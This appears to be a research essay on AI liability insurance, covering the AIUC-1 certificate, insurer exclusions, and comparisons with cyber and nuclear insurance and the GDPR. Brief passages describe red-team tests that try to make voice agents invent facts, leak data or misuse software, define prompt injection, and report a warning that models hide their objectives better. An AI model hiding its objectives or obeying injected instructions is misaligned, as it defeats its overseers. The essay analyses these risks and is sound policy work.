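The best-documented case is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents that answer phone calls. It was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide by Limebear, an ElevenLabs employee, describes how a company obtains the AIUC-1 certificate.

Auditors first compare the company's agents, policies and safeguards with the standard, which has 51 requirements and 130 controls. Sixty-five controls are mandatory, and the rest apply depending on what the agent does. A company must restrict its agents' access to data, prevent unauthorised actions, log activity, pass difficult cases to a human, and have separate plans for three kinds of failure. It must also guard against people using its agents for cyberattacks or to cause a catastrophe.

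The company then fixes whatever the auditors found missing. This is when the standard can change the company's conduct. According to the start-up newsletter Why You Should Join, AIUC offers better terms for safer systems and requires the owners of riskier ones to fix them before they can buy cover.

Next, AIUC tests the working system with thousands of simulated conversations based on real failures. It tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data, break its instructions or misuse the business software it controls. ElevenLabs' agents, for example, went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories. An auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. The process takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

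ElevenLabs does not state its policy's coverage limit and says little about the terms. The wording does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what would void the cover. Insurers can generally refuse to pay if a client misstated an important fact when it applied. It is also unclear whether cover ends if an agent fails a quarterly test. If it does, the insurer has strong leverage over the client all year, much more than if the client loses only its badge.

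Suppose a certified voice agent wrongly tells a house buyer that a flat has no outstanding debts, and she sues the estate agency for €40,000. The insurer would need to establish what the agent said, whether the agency was legally liable and whether the policy covered that type of mistake. The activity logs that AIUC-1 requires would help. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying foundation model, but concede that without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether an invented fact came from the model or from how the customer set it up.

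AIUC has a conflict of interest that such a certificate does not remove. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and arranges the insurance. A lenient standard would attract more customers but also lead to more claims for whoever bears the losses. BSI, the British standards body, provides an outside check by auditing clients' policies and operational controls. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about earlier security certificates, thinks each takes several cycles to settle as auditors compete and buyers learn what to look for.

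### Did buyers change anything?

The evidence that certification changes how companies behave comes almost entirely from ElevenLabs, which sells the certified product. One of its customers, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, got a voice agent certified in four weeks. ElevenLabs says the process strengthened the agent's security, but it doesn't report how often the agent failed before and after. According to Limebear, configuring the tests took the customer less than two hours of engineering time.

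The small amount of work needed suggests either that the customer had few faults to fix or that its supplier had already fixed them. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform start with up to 75 per cent of the requirements met. If it added those safeguards to obtain certification, AIUC-1 improved every customer's agents, even for customers that never wanted insurance. If it already had them, the certificate only described existing practice. ElevenLabs says it had safeguards from the beginning, so the certificate at least partly described existing practice.

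No AI insurer appears to have published figures on claims. Losses known from other sources are too varied to be much help. Allen lists a payment of 812 Canadian dollars over a false answer from Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Showing that certification reduces losses would take a long time. If 2 per cent of uncertified companies had a claim each year and certification halved that rate, an insurer would need roughly 2,300 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. For now, the better measure would be each agent's failure rate at its first test and at each later quarterly test. AIUC should already have those numbers.

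### What frontier developers can buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the broker Aon had arranged up to $300 million of cover for OpenAI against emerging AI risks. According to a Reuters summary of the article (Dey, 2025), another source put the figure significantly lower, but both sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI's lawsuits could cost. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, and 1.5 per cent of the $20 billion that Trout considers the most any large company can buy across all its insurance.

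Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on AI risks, said the insurance industry lacked the capacity to cover companies that provide models. Insurers can bear one very large loss if they share it. They worry more about a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. An insurer that sold $25 million policies to 1,000 companies that relied on the same faulty model could owe $25 billion.

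Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. If that is right, Anthropic could not get enough cover by shopping around or paying more. The company also disclosed that insurance did not pay for all of the copyright settlement, and that it has promised some customers unlimited compensation for certain legal claims. It had $131 billion in cash before its offering, enough to pay a claim the size of the settlement without insurance, so lack of cover matters less to Anthropic than to the people a much larger accident would harm.

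OpenAI has considered using investors' money to set up a captive, an insurance company it would own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some risks since the 2010s. A captive gives an outside underwriter a reason to inspect the company's models only if the captive passes some of the risk on to a reinsurer.

Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that paid $200,000 in that period and then lost $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000. The main exception is intellectual property claims, which OpenAI, Anthropic and others agree to cover.

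A customer might claim on its own insurance, but that policy may now exclude AI. If the customer bought a special AI policy instead, that policy might exclude faults in the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend. AIUC-1 does not help, because it contains no controls for model suppliers. Insurers therefore have very little money at stake in how well a frontier developer tests its models, and their conditions apply mostly to companies that build products on those models.

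### Exclusions compared with conditions

An insurer that excludes AI doesn't require its client to adopt any safety practices. If two retailers use the same chatbot, and one tests it every week while the other never has, Verisk's exclusion form CG 40 47 removes the same coverage from both. Verisk's description of the form includes no exception for companies that test. AIUC would treat the two differently, because the second retailer would have to pass the tests before it could buy a policy.

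Exclusions may still make companies more careful than silent cover did, where policies didn't mention AI. When a retailer's chatbot made a mistake under silent cover, the insurer paid, and it charged careless retailers no more than careful ones. With an exclusion, each retailer pays for its own chatbot's mistakes and saves money by preventing them. This incentive is weak for a small company that couldn't pay a large claim anyway, and absent for one that hasn't noticed the change in its policy. Even where the incentive works, the company must choose its precautions without help from an insurer that has seen other companies' accidents.

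Many people in insurance expect exclusions to lead to conditional cover. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts "repurchase demand", as clients try to buy back the cover they have lost. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who advises insurers, calls the exclusions "an opportunity to sell more coverage" in Covington's *Who Is Liable When Artificial Intelligence Makes Mistakes* (2026). Trout sees start-ups competing to fill the gaps. A Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries supports this expectation. More than 90 per cent wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it.

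Demand for AI-specific cover need not lead to safety conditions. A client that has lost its cover can choose between AIUC, which tests its system for weeks, and Testudo, which promises not to carry out an invasive audit. Other things being equal, a busy client will choose Testudo, and a client that expects to fail the tests has even more reason to. To compete, insurers that set conditions have to offer a lower price or a higher limit, or rely on their clients' customers to insist on a certificate. Armilla tells AI vendors that their customers may require them to have cover, but Armilla profits if vendors believe this.

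An insurer can also combine an exclusion with a condition. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the British law firm Slaughter and May, describe endorsements that restore AI cover under well-defined conditions. For example, an insurer could exclude losses caused by AI agents unless a person had approved every payment above £10,000. The client would then have a financial reason to adopt that safeguard. This seems the most promising use of exclusions, although it depends on the insurer knowing which safeguards work.

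Conditions also vary in strictness. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards deal with facts invented by AI. AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards and requires the agent to pass outside tests. A framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends safeguards but requires none. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard covers the problem only through a general control on checking outputs. ISO 42001, an international management standard, doesn't mention it and leaves each organisation to define and document its own checks. If an insurer accepted ISO 42001, its client could therefore meet the condition with paperwork. Trout and two of those colleagues work for AIUC, though they acknowledge that their standard is more burdensome and changes more often.

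*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by the OECD, urges insurers to require controls for AI as they do for cyber risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that insurers' nervousness about AI may raise safety standards, even though they mean only to protect themselves. Both arguments rest on the history of cyber insurance, whose record is disputed.

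### Does the retreat slow adoption?

Allen makes a different objection, that exclusions may slow the spread of AI without making it safer. He argues that many companies treat an activity they can't insure as almost banned, so insurers could end up as restrictive as a strict regulator without setting any standards that a company could meet. He wants the US government to support a database of AI incidents, common standards and a public backstop for the largest losses, so that insurers can offer cover with conditions.

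The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether insurers can cover AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop. Allen accepts that recent launches of AI-specific policies give this view some support, but notes that their coverage limits are small.

There is little direct evidence that a lack of insurance cover has slowed companies' use of AI. The Geneva Association's survey shows that companies want insurance, but not that they cancelled projects for lack of it. Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but they gave fear of errors as the reason. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025. The standard exclusions took effect only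 in January 2026, so the effect Allen fears may not have had time to appear.

Slower adoption would prevent some harm, since a company can't injure customers with a chatbot it doesn't launch. But it would keep useful systems from replacing worse ones, and would most affect small companies that can't afford to go uninsured. It would reduce catastrophic risks only indirectly, by cutting the income of frontier developers, which would continue training new models.

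### How policy wordings travel abroad

The American exclusions are attracting attention abroad. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, an Australian trade report, says that most insurers worldwide draw on the Insurance Services Office's expertise in policy wording. That is probably an overstatement, since its forms are written for American insurers. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, says in the report that the industry is moving from discussion to implementation, but the report names no Australian insurer that has adopted an exclusion.

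Insurers sell affirmative AI cover across borders through Lloyd's. Armilla, working from Canada, evaluates the systems, underwriters in London bear the risk, and the first clients were American. Chaucer, the lead underwriter, says the policy has global territorial limits, so it can cover claims from anywhere. If Armilla required a company to fix a fault before it could buy a policy, the company's foreign customers would benefit too.

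AIUC-1 is the clearest example of a safety condition being applied across borders. A Californian company wrote the standard, a British body audits against it, and the Italian property site Immobiliare.it used it to test an agent that answers Italian customers. No law required any of this. But Immobiliare.it came to the standard through its supplier, ElevenLabs, and nothing published shows that an insurer demanded it.

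Reinsurers could spread exclusions more easily than the minimum controls that Trout and colleagues hope they will spread, because an exclusion takes a paragraph in a contract, while a minimum control requires someone to inspect the client. There appears to be no public case of a reinsurer making AI safety tests a condition for the insurers it covers.

China is moving in the opposite direction from the United States. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, which name AI as a priority and call for specialised products and reserves. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells trial policies for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content. Allen describes a policy designed to speed up AI adoption and mentions no safety tests among its aims. A Chinese developer that can buy cover at home on those terms does not need to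 meet the conditions of an insurer in London or San Francisco.

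## What insurers did for cybersecurity and nuclear safety

People who doubt that insurance can make AI safer usually cite cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft, while supporters cite nuclear insurers, whose engineers inspect American power plants. Insurers set conditions in both markets, but pressure from attackers, regulators and the industries themselves often led to the same changes.

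### From breach cover to demands for controls

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about thefts of their personal data. People who learned of a theft began to sue, and insurers began to sell policies that paid the legal costs. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) trace the cyber insurance industry to those policies in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. They cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on finding and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers later added coverage for other attacks, including ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

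The US government hoped the cyber insurance market would make companies more secure. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to work out what was slowing the market's growth. In theory, insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for them, and revise their terms every year, while a single regulation could take many years.

Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires, and most set premiums by a client's revenue and industry. When ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 rose far beyond their predictions, insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums and became stricter about whom they would cover. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), insurers now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides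 a password, and endpoint detection, which is software that watches each computer for signs of an attack.

### Did insurers spread multi-factor authentication?

Tech Policy Press credits insurers with turning safeguards such as multi-factor authentication into industry standards. Insurers had leverage because a company renewing its policy had to say that it used multi-factor authentication. But ransomware gave uninsured companies a reason to adopt it too, and some regulators acted earlier. New York's financial regulator required the banks and insurers it supervises to use it for remote access by March 2018, before the surge in claims. In May 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

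Insurers neither discovered multi-factor authentication nor were the first to demand it, but they may have carried it to companies that no rule required to use it, such as a regional builder or a chain of dentists. Even at those companies, a "yes" on the insurer's form can overstate the change, because a company can use multi-factor authentication and forget to switch it on for some old accounts.

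Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the control's spread insurers caused. Renewal dates could be used to make one. Suppose an insurer began requiring the control in January 2021. A client whose policy expired that month had to comply eleven months before a similar client whose policy expired in December, though both faced the same criminals and laws. If clients with earlier renewals adopted the control earlier, the insurer probably caused the difference. Insurers have the records needed for this comparison. Without it, the history shows at most that insurers sped up the adoption of a control that security experts already recommended.

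### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument

Daniel Schwarcz, a sceptic of regulation by insurance, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that cyber insurance helped companies cover the costs of attacks and avoid lawsuits but did little to prevent attacks. They expect the same of AI insurance and give five reasons in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

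Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than thefts of personal data, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

Insurers were also bad at judging individual clients' security. A questionnaire can show that a company encrypts its data, but not that it does so properly. A thorough technical inspection costs money and irritates the client, who can go to a competitor that asks for less. So most insurers based their prices on revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security still paid the same premium.

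The third difficulty was knowing which controls to demand. Insurers should have been able to learn this from claims, but they often could not tell which safeguards a hacked client had in place. The lawyers they send to oversee the investigation sometimes don't want that written down, in case someone uses it in court.

Fourth, one failure can hit thousands of an insurer's clients at once, because companies depend on the same few systems, such as Microsoft Windows and Amazon's cloud. Many insurers responded by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, and by strictly limiting how much cover they sold. These insurers therefore have little to lose from the worst attacks and little reason to prevent them.

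An insurer that has no data, cannot inspect clients and does not know what works gets more for its money from lawyers who make a client harder to sue than from trying to prevent harm. Trout agrees that this happens, and describes cases in which the insurer's lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the hacked company, so the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

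Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. For example, if a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the victim may never know that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to count.

They conclude that governments should require reporting, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers. They point out that Congress did not pass a law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Washington meeting. But they admit that regulators would struggle to decide which safeguards to require. If nobody knows which safeguards work, a compulsory test could be as useless as an insurer's questionnaire. Their argument is therefore strongest as a case for compulsory incident reports, which would help show which safeguards work.

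### Trout's reply

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks the sceptics end it too early. He says cyber insurers no longer rely only on annual questionnaires but also scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from start-ups and from cloud providers that already hold much of the information. He does not say how many clients they scan, and Schwarcz and Wolff, writing a few months earlier, report that many insurers still depend on questionnaires. Trout's longer paper also cites a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which found that big data and AI had changed insurers' behaviour very little. That study may be too old to settle the matter.

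Red-teaming, or trying to make an AI system misbehave, is the AI equivalent of a scan. Trout notes that red-teaming a live AI system is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant, so insurers can get data without waiting for accidents. The quarterly tests behind the AIUC-1 certificate, which his employer runs, follow this approach.

Second, he argues that an insurer can refuse to cover a client that lacks a given control, even if it can't work out how much the control is worth. For AI, he suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. This answers the objection about pricing but not the one about evidence. Security experts understood multi-factor authentication long before insurers required it, whereas Schwarcz and Wolff see agreement in AI only on broad ideas such as audits and testing.

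Third, Trout argues that cyber insurance has been profitable, so insurers must be pricing the risk reasonably well overall. He measures profitability by the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it earns. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent.

| Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|
| WannaCry attack, 2017 | $60 million of insured losses |
| NotPetya attack, 2017 | $3 billion of insured losses |
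| Loss ratio across the industry, 2017 | 32.4 per cent, lower than in earlier years |
| Insurers of the largest and most complex risks, 2015–2017 | Only about the worst 5 per cent paid out more than they earned |
| CrowdStrike software failure, 2024 | $400 million to $1.5 billion of insured losses, and no large rise in premiums in early reports |

These figures show that insurers protected themselves, but they are much weaker evidence of whether insurers understood the risk. A ratio of 32.4 per cent is below the target range, and Trout says that a ratio under 40 per cent suggests overcharging. He also attributes part of the profit to exclusions and low limits. Insurers paid less than a third of the roughly $10 billion that NotPetya cost the world.

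Loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the Covid pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and notes that the ratios later recovered. The pandemic can't fully explain the jump, though, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge in ransomware claims to 2019.

Trout concedes that profits don't show how accurately insurers price each client. He argues that even a crude premium grows with a company's size, so it discourages the company from expanding a risky business too quickly. This effect would probably be weak. Insurers quoted him annual premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the cover, so the $2 billion of cover he wants for frontier developers would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer with $10 billion of revenue would pay at most 2 per cent of it, and a crude premium would not fall if the developer tested its models more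 carefully.

Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff more than their papers' titles suggest. Both sides expect insurers to price AI companies' risks crudely and, left alone, to avoid covering the largest ones. Both want governments to make companies disclose more, and both welcomed California's 2025 law requiring large developers to report on their safeguards. But Trout wants the law to go on to make developers buy cover for catastrophes, preferably from an insurer they own together, while Schwarcz and Wolff want it to regulate safety directly. In earlier work, Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham accepted that such mutual insurers can reduce losses, so the disagreement is partly about whether AI companies would ever form one.

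### How American nuclear insurance works

In the 1950s American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants unless they could buy affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes a widespread view at the time that nuclear power needed a limit on what companies could owe after an accident. Congress set one in 1957. According to an early study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, insurers pooled their money to provide a first layer of cover, the government promised to pay claims above it, and total payouts for one accident could not exceed $560 million.

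Congress later replaced the government's layer with one that the industry pays for. The statute (OpenJurist) requires owners of large reactors to carry as much private liability insurance as they can buy and to join a plan that charges them further premiums after an accident. The first layer is now $500 million for each site, and the two layers together total about $16 billion. An accident at one plant could cost every other owner more than $150 million per reactor. This gives owners a financial reason to care about each other's safety that AI developers lack.

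Reitze and Rowe (1987) criticized the limit, calling the protection "only the illusion of coverage", and proposed a compensation fund paid for by the electricity companies. Economists worry that a company takes less care if it knows its liability is capped. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, answers that bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway, so a cap does no harm if it is well above what the company could pay. He suggested that raising an AI cap much beyond $200 billion would not make developers more careful. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed, so a $200 billion cap could now spare a developer damages it could afford.

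American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an insurance pool, sells liability cover for nuclear plants. Its nuclear engineers inspect the plants and give their owners recommendations. The inspections produce an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Because ANI has no competitor, a plant's owner can't switch to an insurer with easier inspections. ANI has made money, but after inflation it offers little more cover than in 1957. This suggests that private AI cover may not grow quickly even after insurers gain experience.

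### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout cites insurers' estimate of the risk of a serious reactor accident as evidence that they can judge rare disasters. He says they put it at about one in 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A 1975 government study had put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000, and Trout says the insurers' estimate proved closer to what happened.

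No insurer stated that figure. Paul Chernick and colleagues inferred it in 1981, in a report for the NRC, by working backwards from premiums:

chance of a large accident ≈ premium × share of premium available for claims × share of claims due to large accidents ÷ cost of a large accident

ANI charged an average of $380,000 per reactor for liability cover. Chernick and colleagues assumed that 70 per cent of this was available for claims, that large accidents caused 99 per cent of claims by value, and that a large accident would cost the pool $73 million to $93 million. With these figures, the formula gives a probability of a large accident between one in 353 and one in 277. After adjusting for investment income and refunds and repeating the exercise for property insurance, they estimated the probability at about one in 400, with a range from one in 750 to one in 200.

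The premiums were from 1981, two years after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Some of the numbers in the formula also came from that accident. By then, American reactors of the same broad type had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 excluding the small early ones, with one such accident. The estimate of one in 400 therefore closely matched a record that insurers had already seen. Trout describes their pricing as accurate "at least as early as the 1970s", but premiums from 1981 can't show that.

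In 1973, before the accident, Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, used a similar method to make an estimate for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant itself, according to a review held by the NRC. His estimate was one in 1,700. Chernick and colleagues doubted his method because he used only the price of the last $1 million of cover, which owners had to buy whatever it cost.

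Part of the gap may also come from definitions, since the government's figure covered melted reactor cores, whereas insurers pay for any accident that leads to large claims. But the gap is too wide for this to explain easily. If the government's figure had been right, a premium of about $12,700, a thirtieth of what ANI charged, would have covered the liability risk.

| Estimate | Accidents expected in the 517 reactor-years to 1981 | Accidents expected in roughly 4,500 reactor-years since |
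|---|---|---|
| One in 400 (from 1981 premiums) | 1.3 | 11 |
| One in 1,700 (from 1973 premiums) | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| One in 20,000 (government, 1975) | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Actual accidents | 1 | 0 |

The last column assumes about 100 reactors operating for 45 years. The government's estimate looks badly wrong for the early period, since it implied only about a one-in-40 chance of an accident like Three Mile Island by 1981. But one in 400 was far too high for the decades that followed, unless reactors became much safer. They probably did, because owners and the regulator made many changes after the accident.

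Experts disagreed at the time about the risk of core damage. The NRC (1982) circulated a study of near-misses that estimated severe core damage would occur once every 220 to 590 reactor-years, which supports the insurers' figure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body, replied that this estimate was thirty times too high, partly because the study ignored recent repairs, according to a letter from the NRC (1983). Trout relies on a later NRC paper, *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), which also infers the risk from near-misses. Hanson (2021), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, approved a draft report to Congress that puts the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States at about 0.005 a year, or roughly one in 19,000 a year for each of 94 reactors.

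The episode supports the modest claim that insurers with money at stake were more pessimistic about 1970s reactors than the government's experts were, and closer to the truth.

### Insurers, the regulator and the industry's own inspectors

Trout says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But insurers were one of three sets of inspectors, and the other two could impose stronger sanctions.

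The NRC can refuse or withdraw a licence. It has built a separate risk model for each plant, and from 1988 it made owners look for weaknesses they could fix cheaply. GlobalSpec quotes an NRC official saying even the best-rated reactors receive thousands of hours of inspection a year.

INPO also inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Trout describes a case in which managers ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs. An insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, did add to INPO's influence. This mutual, owned by the electricity companies, requires its members to belong to INPO, so a company that left INPO would also lose that cover.

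ANI's surcharges look small next to the cost of an idle reactor. In 1981 a reactor's average liability premium was $380,000 a year. The mutual's policy for replacement power, which covered only long outages after an accident, paid up to $156 million for the last two years of a two-and-a-half-year outage. That averages $1.5 million a week, a rough guide to what an idle reactor cost its owner. An owner therefore stood to lose far more if the regulator closed the plant for a week than if the insurer raised the premium. The insurers did not fear ruin either. Chernick and colleagues found that the worst possible accident would have cost the members they sampled no more than 10 per cent of one year's profits, and many members barely mentioned Three Mile Island in their annual reports.

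American Nuclear Insurers' ratings of plants agree with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with the mostly private safety index of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. This suggests that the insurer's engineers are competent, but the ratings would also agree if the engineers added nothing to what the other inspectors had found. All three organizations have inspected every American plant, so there is no group of plants without insurer inspections for comparison.

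Foreign reinsurers also supported the system, and in 1980 they would have paid half of the pool's maximum loss of $460 million. The accounts of the system do not mention any safety conditions of their own that these reinsurers attached.

### Which precedent AI resembles

| Condition | Cyber insurance | Nuclear insurance | Frontier AI developers | Other companies using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few insured companies | No | Yes | Yes | No |
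| Fast-changing risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside attackers | Nearly always | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Compulsory cover | No | Yes | No | No |

Companies that merely use AI resemble the clients of cyber insurers. There are too many of them to inspect closely, and they can shop around for an insurer that asks little of them. Some harms would come from mistakes instead of attacks, which makes those harms easier to prevent. But AI is changing so fast that an insurer's records will soon be out of date, whether the harms come from mistakes or attacks.

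There are few enough frontier developers for each to have resident inspectors, as nuclear plants do. Trout suggests that developers could lend their own engineers to a shared insurer, as nuclear companies have done. But the inspectors' job would be harder. A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful, while a developer may replace its best model within months. A reactor also runs the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at hiding their objectives. That weakens Trout's argument that cheap tests can replace a history of accidents.

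Compulsory cover is the only condition in the table that a government could change directly. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers who choose and pay their certifiers will tend to get lenient ones, and proposes mandatory insurance as a remedy. The nuclear example only partly supports that remedy, because competing insurers could be lenient too. ANI's engineers could be strict because owners had to have cover and nobody else sold it.

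Both markets also grew out of legislation. California's breach law led to the lawsuits that cyber insurers first covered, and the Price-Anderson Act led insurers to cover nuclear risks they had previously refused. Insurers then asked for measures that those laws did not mention, such as endpoint detection. A reactor owner that lost its insurance would have to prove to the NRC that it could pay claims some other way or lose its licence, whereas an AI developer that lost its insurance could keep operating without it.

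## How the GDPR spread beyond Europe

The cyber and nuclear insurance markets grew mostly inside one country. Privacy rules are the best-documented case of a standard that crossed borders, and researchers have measured how far they spread and how investors reacted.

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data. It may collect only what it needs, must explain how it uses the data, and must let people see their data and often have it deleted. It must also report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours.

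Many of these duties already existed in older European law, but the fines for breaking them were small. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the maximum fine used to range from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. It is now €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum rose to €40 million, more than 66 times the old maximum in any country.

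### How the law reaches a foreign company

Suppose a Californian company sells software for sending newsletters. EU privacy rules can reach it in six ways.

The GDPR covers companies in the EU wherever their users live. It also covers foreign companies that deliberately serve people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Californian company that markets to people in Germany must therefore follow it for its subscribers there, but not for those in Texas. Enforcement is harder if a company has no assets in Europe to seize. Italy, Greece and France each fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputed that the law applied to it.

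**Processor contracts.** A German shop that hires a Californian company to send its newsletters remains responsible for its customers' data. The GDPR requires the shop to sign a contract that obliges the company to follow the shop's instructions, keep the data secure, allow audits and bind its subcontractors to the same duties. If the company uses a support firm in India, that firm must accept those duties too. The shop has a reason to check that its suppliers comply, because customers can sue it over some of their violations.

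Before the data leaves Europe, the shop and its supplier must usually sign standard transfer clauses written by the European Commission. In them, the supplier promises to protect the data, and the shop's customers can enforce many of those promises themselves.

**Adequacy decisions.** The two companies can skip the clauses if the Commission has decided that the supplier's country protects data adequately. Japan obtained such a decision in January 2019, after writing extra rules for data from the EU. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, disputes the common view that the EU imposes its privacy rules through market power, and describes a process with more negotiation.

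Other countries have passed laws similar to the GDPR, partly to make data transfers easier and partly because the European text is ready to use. Brazil passed one in 2018, and Switzerland brought its law into line with the GDPR in 2023. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025), a study of Swiss websites' privacy policies, notes that there is little evidence on what such borrowed laws achieve.

Finally, the company may apply one standard worldwide, giving Texans the same rights as Germans, because running two systems costs more or because privacy attracts customers.

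Only the last of these is the company's free choice. A processor contract resembles a condition an investor or insurer might set, but the law requires the German shop to insist on it.

### Bradford's five conditions

The law professor Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules through companies' worldwide practices or through foreign laws. Frankenreiter, in *The Missing “California Effect” in Data Privacy Law*, lists the five conditions that she thinks the EU must meet to regulate the world alone:

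- **Market size:** foreign companies would lose too much by leaving.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the EU can write detailed rules and punish companies that break them.
- **Stringent standards:** its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them usually meets the others.
- **Inelastic targets:** whatever the EU regulates can't move away to escape the rules. Consumers rarely emigrate to avoid a regulation, whereas capital moves easily.
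- **Non-divisibility:** the company finds it impossible or too expensive to follow different rules in different markets.

Cars are the usual example of non-divisibility. A manufacturer that must meet California's emission limits may prefer to build one clean model for the whole United States. Websites are less clearly non-divisible, since software can treat visitors from different countries differently.

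### What websites did

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. Most websites load material from other companies' servers, such as those of advertising networks and analytics services, and each of these companies can learn something about the visitor. The average site contacted about 15 outside domains, of which between six and seven set a cookie, a small file that lets the domain recognise the visitor later.

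The study sorted the websites by where their owners and audiences were located. It compared each site before and after the GDPR took effect, allowing for the upward trend in the use of outside services.

| Owner and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Sites | Immediate change in outside domains | Immediate change in domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU owner, EU audience | Yes | 21,527 | −7.6% | −10.4% |
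| EU owner, other audience | Yes | 7,600 | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Foreign owner, EU audience | Yes | 12,973 | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Foreign owner, other audience | No | 68,567 | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a Brussels effect. Sites that the law did not bind also cut back, and there were enough of them that the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the fall was only 2.2 per cent of 15 domains, or about a third of a domain per site, and by November these sites contacted more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies also returned to its earlier level before dropping again in the autumn.

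Some of the sites in that row may have had European visitors. Peukert and colleagues classified a site as serving Europeans if it had a European web address, used an official EU language other than English, or appeared in a traffic ranking for an EU country. An American hobby site with a few hundred Irish readers could fail all three tests, yet its owner might have removed trackers for fear that the law applied. An advertising network that changed its code for every customer would also have reduced the count on sites whose owners did nothing.

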